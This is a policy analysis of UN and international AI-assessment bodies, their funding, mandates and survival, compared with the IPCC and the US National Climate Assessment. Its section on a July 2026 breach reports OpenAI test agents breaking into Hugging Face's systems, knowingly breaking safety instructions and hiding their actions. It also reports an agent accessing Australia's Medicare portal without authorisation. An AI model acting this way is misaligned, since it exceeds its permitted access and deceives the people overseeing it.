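The co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations. Bengio explained why in June, after several delegations had asked. He said the Global Dialogue is where countries bring their own values and preferences to the evidence, and that if the panel did this itself, it would quickly become politicised and find it harder to stick to the facts.

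The choice to leave out policy recommendations follows from the resolution, but it was also prudent. Recommending licences for powerful models, for example, would have confirmed Lovelace's claim that the UN was trying to regulate AI. Recommending technology transfer would have pleased the Group of 77 but annoyed the countries that own the technology. Leaving both out gave each side less to object to, but it disappointed governments that had asked for practical advice.

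Ressa was less careful about the distinction. She told the delegates that making policy was their job, but she also asked them to act on the report and wished them courage. Guterres went further in the press release and urged all leaders to act "without delay". These appeals do not appear to have changed the panel's findings, but a hostile government could quote them as evidence that the assessment is part of a campaign.

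The members may find the line harder to keep to in their thematic briefs. One of the planned subjects is how effective existing instruments for governing AI are. Saying that one kind of law works and another does not would probably give readers a strong idea of which to choose. The panel also published a brief in September 2026.

### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, and it was open to all 193 member states. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received during the consultations beforehand, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first.

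The United States attended, although it had voted against the panel and skipped the launch of the Dialogue. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation, meaning that no minister or senior political figure came.

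The United States would have stayed away if it really regarded the meeting as illegitimate. It presumably wanted to hear the discussion and put its view on record without giving the meeting much prestige. This suits the panel fairly well, since its findings reach at least one American official who works on the subject. Still, the Report had a stronger link to the American government when the Commerce Department nominated an adviser.

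CSIS predicted in 2025 that Washington's rejection would greatly reduce the Dialogue's relevance, because global governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology. The prediction is sound for rules, but an assessment depends much less on American consent, because the panel's members can read research from Stanford or OpenAI whether or not the State Department approves of the panel.

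Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion among policy specialists, some of whom thought the panel had already made a difference. In their view, its report had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building. More than one participant saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the governance of AI, while others found the debate abstract. Within a week of the report's publication, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

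### Money

The General Assembly gave the panel work every year but no budget of its own. Guterres has to staff it from existing resources by borrowing from the UN's agencies and departments. If the UN has to cut spending, the panel will compete for resources with everything else those offices do.

The United States has the largest assessed share of the UN's regular budget, so it can hurt the panel by paying late or paying less, without mentioning the panel. The penalty for late payment is weak, because a member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

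Voluntary contributions can fill some of the gap. Spain had offered to host the first meeting in person, and in June Bengio told the Assembly that the Madrid meeting had been vital and asked delegates to help fund more. But a government that pays for meetings this year may not pay next year. The resolution also invites private companies to contribute, so an AI developer could legally make a large donation, which would embarrass the panel. Donors' contributions must be public, so readers would at least know about it.

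The panel also relies on the goodwill of its members, who have other jobs. Ressa said they had all spent far more time on the first report than they expected. They have agreed to serve for three years.

### The end of the terms

All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The Assembly did not stagger them, though doing so would have kept some experienced members at each changeover, and the resolution does not specify whether members can serve again. If the next panel starts from nothing that month and must report by the summer, it will face the same rush as the first.

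The Assembly also has to decide whether there will be another panel. The resolution says only that the Assembly "may" consider continuing the panel and the Dialogue during the review of the Global Digital Compact, and does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The Group of 77 had wanted continuity "under a strong intergovernmental framework", so this was one of the points on which it settled for less.

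Tanner and colleagues expect the review to coincide with the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, but the resolution places it in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which does not open until September 2027. By the later date, the panel would have produced its first full annual report, giving governments more to judge it by.

The Dialogue is scheduled for less time than the panel. The Assembly decided that the Dialogue should meet every year but arranged only the 2026 and 2027 meetings, and the specialists in July understood the mandate to cover only one more session. The panel's term runs for nearly two years after that session. Without a third Dialogue, the panel's members could still write a report in 2028, but they would not have the meeting where they are supposed to present it. They would have to rely on their briefings to the Assembly, where each government has three minutes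 to respond.

China may not need the Dialogue for much longer. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai. The Chinese government still supports the UN panel, but it will soon have its own forum for discussing capacity-building.

### A new Secretary-General

Guterres, the panel's strongest supporter, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor will decide how many staff the panel gets within the existing budget. If the Assembly renews the panel on the same terms, the new Secretary-General will also draw up the list of candidates in 2029.

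The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, like the other four permanent members, can veto a candidate, a power it lacked in February. AI is unlikely to be the main issue in the choice of Secretary-General. But the United States, which has also withdrawn from the IPCC, has no reason to favour a candidate who promises more scientific panels, and a cautious candidate might prefer not to mention this one.

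## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the renewed demand for safety

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were behind it, according to Masaracchia, writing for the website DataEthics. When the news broke, the Report's second edition was five months old and the UN panel's preliminary report was two weeks old. The panel's next full report was not due until 2027.

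### The panel's first brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. This was two months after OpenAI's confirmation, in the week world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It drew two lessons from the breach. The immediate one concerns neglected cybersecurity basics. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

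Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the reasoning behind the second lesson. Making a system more competent usually reduces the wrong answers it gives out of ignorance, but it may make a system that pursues the wrong goal more dangerous, because better planning helps it reach that goal. The panel's members therefore did not treat the breach as an early problem that better models would solve.

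They separated what the breach shows from what might follow. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Leaving loss of control off the American testing centre's task list is harder to defend now that, as Bengio put it, the conditions for losing control have come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

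The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could respond between annual reports without waiting for a government to ask, because the General Assembly had allowed it to write thematic briefs as needed. In its preliminary report, the panel had promised to use these briefs to address developments as they arose. Its members had been in office since February, and it had a secretariat drawn from several UN bodies. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" instead of waiting for the editors. Two months would hardly have been enough for line-by-line approval like the IPCC's.

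The panel reviews existing evidence rather than inspecting companies, so its members still depended on what others disclosed. OpenAI and Hugging Face released information gradually. Guterres seems to have recognised the problem. When he welcomed the brief, he encouraged experts from the leading AI companies and the AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). His endorsement might bring the panel better information, but it obliges nobody to share anything.

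Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the breach was mainly a failure of corporate oversight and that the panel wrongly presents it as a technical mystery in need of technical fixes. They also object to the panel's opacity and its choice of this incident over others, and they think its brief sidelines companies' legal liability.

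This criticism is partly unfair, since the members reported that cybersecurity had been neglected and discussed incident reporting and independent scrutiny, which are checks on companies. The point about liability is stronger. The panel isn't allowed to prescribe policy, so it couldn't have told governments to make OpenAI pay for the damage, but its members could have reviewed the evidence on whether liability makes companies more careful. They could also answer the complaint about their choice of case by publishing how they pick their subjects.

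### The Report's silence

The Report's team does not appear to have published anything of its own on the breach by early December, although Bengio could have ordered another Key Update, which would have been a suitable format.

He may have seen no need for a second text, since he was already speaking for the panel on the subject and a text under the same chair would have repeated much of the first. The February edition had also covered loss of control before the breach made it front-page news. The breach was the best opportunity since Bletchley to remind ministers why they had commissioned the Report, but the UN panel got the attention instead.

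### Finland and Norway's call

Leaders also had another AI incident on their minds. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed Australia's Medicare statistics portal without authorisation in June, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly summary by the London law firm Fladgate. At the Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

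On the day the panel published its brief, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two people signed it, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Press accounts, including one by dpa-AFX, mistakenly report 22 countries. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

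The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before releasing a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They do not ask companies to pause or slow development.

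The declaration is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* therefore overstates it by describing it as a demand for binding international oversight. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. But according to Enikos' *AI*, a Greek account of the interview, he wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection.

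The declaration supports the assessments only indirectly. Its signatories mention neither the Report nor the UN panel and promise no money or staff. They do want more independent testing and shared incident reports, which would give both assessments better evidence if governments followed through.

A new institution could help the panel, because someone would have to judge whether an AI system had crossed a threshold, and the panel would be a natural source of advice. But an agency with its own inspectors might also take money and attention that the panel needs.

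By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the declaration. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further by proposing a UN framework convention on AI safety. Such a convention could eventually give a scientific panel a treaty to serve, as the IPCC serves the climate convention, but so far it is only one minister's proposal.

### Britain and Canada

In October Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on the science of AI safety. They now call it a partnership on AI security, so the vocabulary of 2025 remained in use after the breach. According to the text printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), the governments' three priorities are to work on compatible standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on frontier AI and ways of evaluating it. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations.

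If the staff come, they will strengthen cooperation on testing rather than on assessment. This is unfortunate for the Report, because Britain and Canada together house its entire secretariat. A joint promise to maintain the secretariat would have given the Report a second government sponsor, but none of the three priorities covers it.

Some of the shared information will also go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. That is sensible for details of a weakness that criminals could exploit, but an assessment can rely only on published information.

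### Macron's two Paris calls

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, some in Paris and others by video, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

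The signatories of the new call want evaluations to cover both malicious use and loss of control, according to Libnanews (2026). The closing statement of Macron's AI Action Summit, twenty-one months earlier, had left out weapons and loss of control. The signatories also want developers to disclose known risks and provide ways of interrupting their models. They credit several earlier efforts, including the Finnish-Norwegian declaration and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, but not the Report, the UN panel or the AI Action Summit.

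The most useful part of the Paris Call for an assessment is a planned public directory of non-sensitive evaluation results. AISI publishes some of its results and the American centre has largely stopped, so the directory could fill a gap. But the French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories and reports the view of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the call lacks teeth. Macron apparently sees the problem too, since he later argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

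Three weeks after the safety call, Macron launched the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). Eight large companies, including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral, agreed to work together on AI projects, and Macron said Europe could win the AI race, according to Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). He also wrote that there would be no mass adoption of AI without trust. His minister Clara Chappaz had said nearly the same about safety in the Report's joint foreword of January 2025. France seems to have pursued both competitiveness and safety throughout, while changing how much it emphasizes each.

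### The summit in Barbados

On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The word "safety" was back in the title of an international AI summit, although it was not part of the series that began at Bletchley.

Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it would be a structure that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. In his opening speech, Guterres said he wanted comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious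 incidents, but not one model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

The only large sum under discussion was for building up AI skills and infrastructure. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, Guterres has proposed a global fund for this purpose, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the hosts' declaration names no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

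The UN panel did get an audience in Bridgetown. One of its members, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, said that AI models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and a thematic paper by the panel stresses the value of testing in local languages. This subject is much closer to what the Group of 77 had asked for than rogue agents are. It should help the panel with governments that suspect that "AI safety" is a concern for rich countries.

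Gill said before the summit that the world was in a good position analytically and that action now had to catch up. He coordinates the panel's secretariat, so he presumably meant this partly as praise for its work. The remark could also become a reason to direct new funding elsewhere.

Guterres's deadline could help the panel, because a framework due in late 2027 would arrive around the time the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether to continue the panel. Governments would find it harder to let the panel lapse if the framework gave it a regular task, such as assessing new kinds of incident. Guterres will have left office before the framework is due. He plans to advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, but the successor could ignore this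 advice.

### Britain's G20 year

In his speech to the General Assembly in September, Burnham promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a suitable forum in one way, because it includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Finnish-Norwegian declaration. Støre has said he would welcome the British presidency taking up his initiative, though Britain was not among the countries that launched it.

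But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain is unlikely to get it to endorse an assessment that the United States opposes. The G20 presidency also changes every year, as the host of the AI summits does, and the next president may prefer another subject. Britain could avoid both problems by commissioning a third edition of the Report on its own and presenting it to the G20, much as it commissioned the first for the AI summits. Burnham's government has not announced any such plan.

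In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. A parliamentary committee had recommended that AISI be established in statute, which could make its access to models less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Without such access, AISI would have fewer results to publish, and the Report's writers would have less evidence about the newest systems.

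### The American position

At the same General Assembly, however, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI, dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax", and said the United States would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all official documents.

A week later, on 29 September, the president met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, so the incidents did have some effect in Washington, despite what the president had said about the warnings. An auditor's findings would help an international assessment only if someone published them.

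The administration also agreed with China on a way to communicate about AI incidents and on a regular dialogue, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September. The American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The two governments might find a shared summary of the evidence useful, but neither has announced a role for the UN panel.

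On 13 October Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told a conference in Singapore that the new problems of cybersecurity "cannot be turned over to the international institutions" and should be a matter for "trusted and willing partners". Even so, the UN expected a senior American diplomat at the meeting in Bridgetown. As in Geneva in July, the United States was willing to listen but did not give the meeting much weight.

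Members of both parties in Congress wanted more. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, they introduced two bills, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and the FRONTIER Act includes independent audits and incident reporting. If incident reports became public, the FRONTIER Act would help the international assessments more than anything the White House did that autumn.

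### Did priorities swing back?

Fewer governments had turned away from AI safety than the headlines of 2025 suggested, so fewer could return to it.

| Government | Early 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Support for the assessments in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A summit on "action", with little on grave risks | A safety call, then an industrial one | No new support announced |
| Britain | Did not sign the Paris statement; AISI renamed | AI a priority for the G20; more money for AISI | Still the Report's main sponsor; no third edition announced |
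| Canada and Australia | Signed the Paris statement | Signed the Finnish-Norwegian declaration | No new support announced |
| China | Signed the Paris statement | Outside the declaration at its launch; dialogue with the United States | No new support announced |
| United States | Did not sign the Paris statement; Vance dismissed "hand-wringing" | Warnings a "hoax"; a voluntary accord | None for either; a national report from Trump's science advisers instead |

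The claim is most accurate for France, where the agreed texts clearly changed, though the December call qualifies it even there. It fits Britain's speeches better than its conduct, since the government never stopped funding AISI or the secretariat. Canada and Australia signed the broad Paris statement in 2025 and the narrower declaration in 2026 without withdrawing from any assessment in between, so their priorities became more urgent but did not reverse. The claim is wrong for the White House, although Trump now wants some promises from the companies.

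Governments also did not return to the 2023 agreement at Bletchley, where the United States and China both signed a text that warned of catastrophic harm. In 2026 many smaller powers signed, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, did not.

The incidents also did more than the assessments to renew demand for safety. The Finnish-Norwegian declaration refers to AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives", but cites neither assessment. Such demand may fade if a year passes without a serious breach. The Paris statement came only fifteen months after the Bletchley Declaration. Fifteen months after September 2026 is December 2027, when the General Assembly may be deciding whether the UN panel continues.

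## Other assessments that lost a sponsor

The United States left the International AI Safety Report about a year ago, too recently to judge the long-term effect, but other assessments have gone without a sponsor for longer. The US government dismissed the people writing its own National Climate Assessment in 2025, and it stopped funding the IPCC twice, in 2017 and 2025. Canada and France had hoped to create an equivalent of the IPCC for artificial intelligence, but the body they set up became part of the OECD in 2024.

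### The US National Climate Assessment

The National Climate Assessment describes how climate change affects the United States. Congress has required it since 1990, and hundreds of scientists help federal agencies write it. About 400 volunteers had started on the sixth edition, due in late 2027, when the Trump administration dismissed them by email at the end of April 2025. The email said only that the scope was "currently being reevaluated", according to MPR News' *White House dismisses authors of major climate report* (2025). TRT World's *Trump administration fires authors of US climate report, jeopardising key assessment* notes that earlier that month the administration had carried out mass firings at the US Global Change Research Program, which oversees the assessment.

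The law still requires an assessment, but past governments have been slow to obey it. George W. Bush's administration published one edition in 2008, four years late and only after a lawsuit. Trump's first administration published another on the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news. His second administration went further and dismissed the writers of the sixth edition before they had written it. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, reports that no work on that edition is under way.

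Within days, on 2 May 2025, the American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the American Meteorological Society (AMS) invited papers for a special collection on climate change in the United States (AGU, 2025). The first paper came out in October 2026, almost eighteen months after the dismissals. According to Idaho Learning News' *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026), the 175 scientists who produced it included many who had worked on earlier editions of the assessment. They reviewed what researchers had learned since 2023 and listed subjects that need more work, such as heat that coincides with wildfire smoke (UA.News, *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*).

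The societies thus kept many of the experts working together and put their findings through peer review. Volunteers also saved older material. RealClimate links to copies of the earlier assessments, and the dismissed staff of the government website climate.gov rebuilt it at a new address.

AGU and AMS could not give their *U.S. Climate Collection* official standing, and the collection states that it is no substitute for the national assessment. Fourteen federal agencies developed the 2023 assessment, the public commented on drafts, and the National Academies reviewed it. City planners, farmers and judges used it. A water utility that wants to know how drought will affect its region will get less help from a journal article about research priorities than from the assessment.

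The societies also could not protect the existing edition. In September 2026 the White House proposed an "amendment and clarification" to the 2023 assessment without consulting its authors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026). The amendment would declare the highest-emission scenario irrelevant to policy and keep it out of authoritative federal work. Scientists had come to regard that scenario as implausible and planned to drop it from the next international report, so the administration has a point about the science. But the usual way to correct an old assessment is to write a new one. If the government does so, a climate skeptic will be in charge, according to van Deelen's *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment* (2026).

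### The IPCC's first American cut

The IPCC charges no membership fees. Governments contribute voluntarily to a trust fund, which mainly covers travel for participants from developing countries and economies in transition. The IPCC (2025) lists every contribution since 1989. By June 2025 the United States had given 53.4 million of the 177.2 million Swiss francs contributed, or 30 percent, more than four times as much as the next-largest contributor, the European Union. The US share in 2016 was 45 percent.

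| Year | United States (million francs) | All contributors (million francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.96 | 4.38 |
| 2017 | 0 | 4.62 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 13.77 |
| 2019 | 0.38 | 5.40 |
| 2021 | 1.31 | 6.65 |
| 2023 | 1.35 | 8.81 |
| 2024 | 1.45 | 5.29 |
| 2025 | 0 | 3.8 |

When the first Trump administration paid nothing in 2017, total contributions rose slightly because European governments gave much more. Norway went from 58,000 francs to 455,000, Sweden from 80,000 to 393,000 and Switzerland from 100,000 to 365,000. Britain's recorded contribution quadrupled, though about half of it was a promise for the next two years. The 2018 total includes similar promises, among them 4.7 million francs from France, which it paid in four yearly instalments.

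The rescue worked, and the United States started paying again in 2018, while Trump was still president, at a fifth of its former level. Its contributions rose under Biden but never returned to the roughly two million francs that had been normal before 2017.

### The second cut and the withdrawal

The break in 2025 affected people as well as money. American delegates stayed away from the IPCC's February meeting in Hangzhou. NASA ended the contract for the technical support unit of Working Group III, the group that assesses ways of cutting emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. The unit gives authors scientific and organisational help, much as the secretariat does for Bengio's Report. Nine of the unit's ten staff were American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from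 Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*.

The administration then dismissed Katherine Calvin as NASA's chief scientist, but she remained co-chair of the IPCC working group. "We see no route to her leaving that role," the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in August 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

Malaysia, the group's other co-chair, also has a support unit. The IPCC's revised 2025 budget sets aside about 900,000 francs for it from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. The American contribution dates from 2023 and 2024, so money from the Biden years was still supporting the group after NASA dropped it.

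In January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. Pielke (2026), in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States*, quotes the order, which defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation and funding as far as the law permits. He argues that the United States helped create the IPCC in the 1980s partly as a check on exaggerated claims about the climate, and that a strong IPCC still serves American interests.

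### How American scientists stayed

IPCC authors must be nominated, and the US government had stopped nominating people, but universities and societies registered as observers can also do so. In March 2025 ten American institutions, including Yale, Princeton and the University of California, formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by AGU. They nominated 282 scientists, of whom the IPCC selected 64. Philanthropies are paying those scientists' travel costs through AGU, according to Folhapress' *Filantropias vão bancar cientistas dos EUA após Trump ordenar saída do painel* (2026). Pamela McElwee, who chairs the alliance's steering committee, did not name the donors.

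A different count gives 46 American authors for the three main reports, down from 210 in the fifth cycle about a decade earlier, according to the extract published by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The larger figure of 64 probably includes other reports and roles. Part of the fall may have come before 2025, so Trump's policy may not explain all of it. Americans were still the largest national group.

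The alliance could not help everyone, because agency rules decide whether federal scientists may take part and the donations do not cover Calvin. In early 2025 The Japan Times (2025) quoted Benjamin Horton, a contributor to earlier reports, who predicted that the IPCC would fail without the United States. Its authors were still meeting on schedule in the spring of 2026, so he has been wrong about the writing so far, though he was closer to right about the funding.

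### Nobody filled the gap in 2025

This time other governments did not make up the difference. Contributions in 2025 totalled 3.8 million francs, about the same as in 2024 without the American share. The IPCC spent 6.9 million that year and took the rest from its reserves. Its secretariat calculated that if contributions and spending plans stay the same, the money will run out by the end of 2028, before the current cycle of reports is finished (IPCC, 2026). Moving every meeting online from 2027 and cancelling translations would avoid that, but scientists and officials in poorer countries would lose the most.

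The United States is only part of the reason for the funding gap. The European Union's recorded contribution fell from 3.1 million francs in 2023 to 40,000 in 2024, while Biden was still president. Skea said in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that he had no "existential angst" about the budget, and the gap is small enough for a handful of rich countries to close, as they did in 2017. In 2025 many of the same governments may have had other uses for the money or doubted that the United States would come back.

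The Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia-Pacific* (2026) attributes the crisis to the IPCC's dependence on a few donors and claims that more than 80 percent of its 195 member governments have never paid. That figure is too high, because the IPCC's table lists more than 60 governments that have paid at some point. It is accurate for a single year such as 2024, when fewer than 30 paid.

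By the autumn of 2026, disputes among the IPCC's remaining member governments were causing it more trouble than the departure of one member. In October they met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time to agree when the next reports should appear. They also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many European, African and island states wanted all three main reports in time for the UN's review of climate action in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya wanted more time, partly so that scientists from poorer countries could contribute properly. The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few members can delay a decision.

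After three days of online talks, the governments agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the timetable until March (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The countries that wanted a later date had first offered a partial budget that would have limited the work. They gave up when China joined the majority, according to a French diplomatic source (La Nación, *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*).

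### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC, in December 2018. In June 2020 they instead launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) with 13 other founding members. Its experts worked in groups on subjects such as responsible AI, data governance and the future of work, with support centres in Montreal and Paris. They mostly carried out practical projects and never produced a regular assessment of the whole field.

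GPAI is a weaker example of a lost sponsor than the climate bodies, because neither founder withdrew. But it was one of several international AI groups with overlapping members, and the OECD already hosted its secretariat and had its own network of AI experts. In July 2024 member governments merged GPAI with the OECD's work on AI.

The merger preserved GPAI's name and its community of experts. It also kept a place for the six GPAI countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, on equal terms with the OECD's 38 members. This partly answers the objection that the OECD's membership is too restricted for it to host an AI assessment, though China is still not a member.

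The merger ended the separate expert group with its own programme. It also ended any realistic chance that GPAI would become the IPCC-style panel that Canada and France had wanted. The Report and the planned UN panel were already taking over that role.

### Why international organisations die, decay or lose members

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied a much larger sample, intergovernmental organisations since 1815, and found in *Death of International Organizations* (2020) that more than a third had ceased to exist. Her *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021) combined historical data with case studies and found that outside shocks were a leading cause of death. The organisations most likely to succumb were new, had few members or lacked a central structure.

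In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra used a survival analysis of 150 organisations to look for the features that protect them. This method follows each organisation from its founding and estimates how its features change the risk that it will end. Only the size of the secretariat mattered significantly. They argue that a large staff can adapt to pressure and resist it. But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, so a big secretariat may be partly a sign of support rather than a cause of survival.

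Organisations can decay while formally surviving. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) studied economic organisations over the decades after the Second World War. It found that about half were working, about a tenth were dead, and nearly 40 percent were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress toward their goals. Gray links an organisation's health to its ability to attract good staff and give them some independence.

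In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas collected about 200 government withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945 and tested whether domestic politics, the organisations themselves or relations between states explained them. Governments were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members or when other states had left, and nationalism was not the main driver.

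### How far this applies to expert panels

These figures cannot be used as odds for an AI assessment. To be on the standard lists of intergovernmental organisations, a body must have been founded by treaty between at least three states and have a permanent secretariat and regular meetings of members. The UN panel and the Report have no founding treaty, and the IPCC would not qualify either, because two UN agencies set it up.

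Some of the explanations apply to these cases better than the numbers do. The finding about secretariats fits both climate cases, because the national assessment stopped once the government had removed its staff and authors, while Working Group III had a second unit in Malaysia. Gray's term "zombie" fairly describes the National Climate Assessment, which still exists in law but has no authors. The risk that comes with being new applies to the UN panel, though it can borrow staff and procedures from an old organisation.

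The results on withdrawal are harder to apply to assessments. A state that leaves a trade bloc gives up benefits that only members receive, but anyone can read an IPCC report. A government therefore loses little by leaving, but staying is also little trouble. That may be why the United States' departure has not led many others to leave either the IPCC or the Report. The governments that wanted to slow the IPCC down had more influence as members.

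An assessment is also easier to revive than a treaty organisation because its main materials, published studies and people who can interpret them, remain when a sponsor leaves. AGU and AMS could put former authors back to work without the government's permission, but a group of trade officials could not do the same with a customs union.

The withdrawal data also end before Trump's second term. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations at once, compared with about 200 withdrawals by all countries over some seventy years. The counts are not strictly comparable, because some of the 66 bodies would not meet the researchers' definition. Still, most of the earlier withdrawals concerned a single organisation, and an assessment's own conduct may matter less when a government leaves dozens together.

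## Which design features help an assessment survive

An assessment's rules affect how much it loses when a sponsor leaves and who can carry on the work, though better rules would probably not have kept the United States in the Report or the IPCC. Almost every protective rule also has a drawback, often that it slows the work.

### Mandate and sponsors

A mandate in a law or a UN resolution protects an assessment because a new minister cannot cancel it by announcement. The General Assembly had already created the UN panel when the United States began to oppose it, so American diplomats could only contest the list of members. The Report's mandate comes from the agreement reached at Bletchley Park, and the governments that met there have no joint body that could renew that agreement.

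A legal mandate doesn't always protect an assessment. US law still requires the National Climate Assessment, but the government, which has to obey that law, wanted to stop the work and dismissed its authors. A legal mandate helps most when someone other than the sponsor can enforce it, for example in court. A mandate also takes longer to get. Sunak commissioned Bengio about a week after proposing an expert panel, while Costa Rica and Spain needed eight months to negotiate the UN panel's terms.

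Having many sponsors spreads the risk if they share the work and the cost. European governments replaced the missing American money in 2017, when the United States stopped paying the IPCC, but not in 2025. The Report has 32 nominating countries and organisations, but Britain does most of the practical work. Without Britain, the Report could lose its office even if the other 31 stayed.

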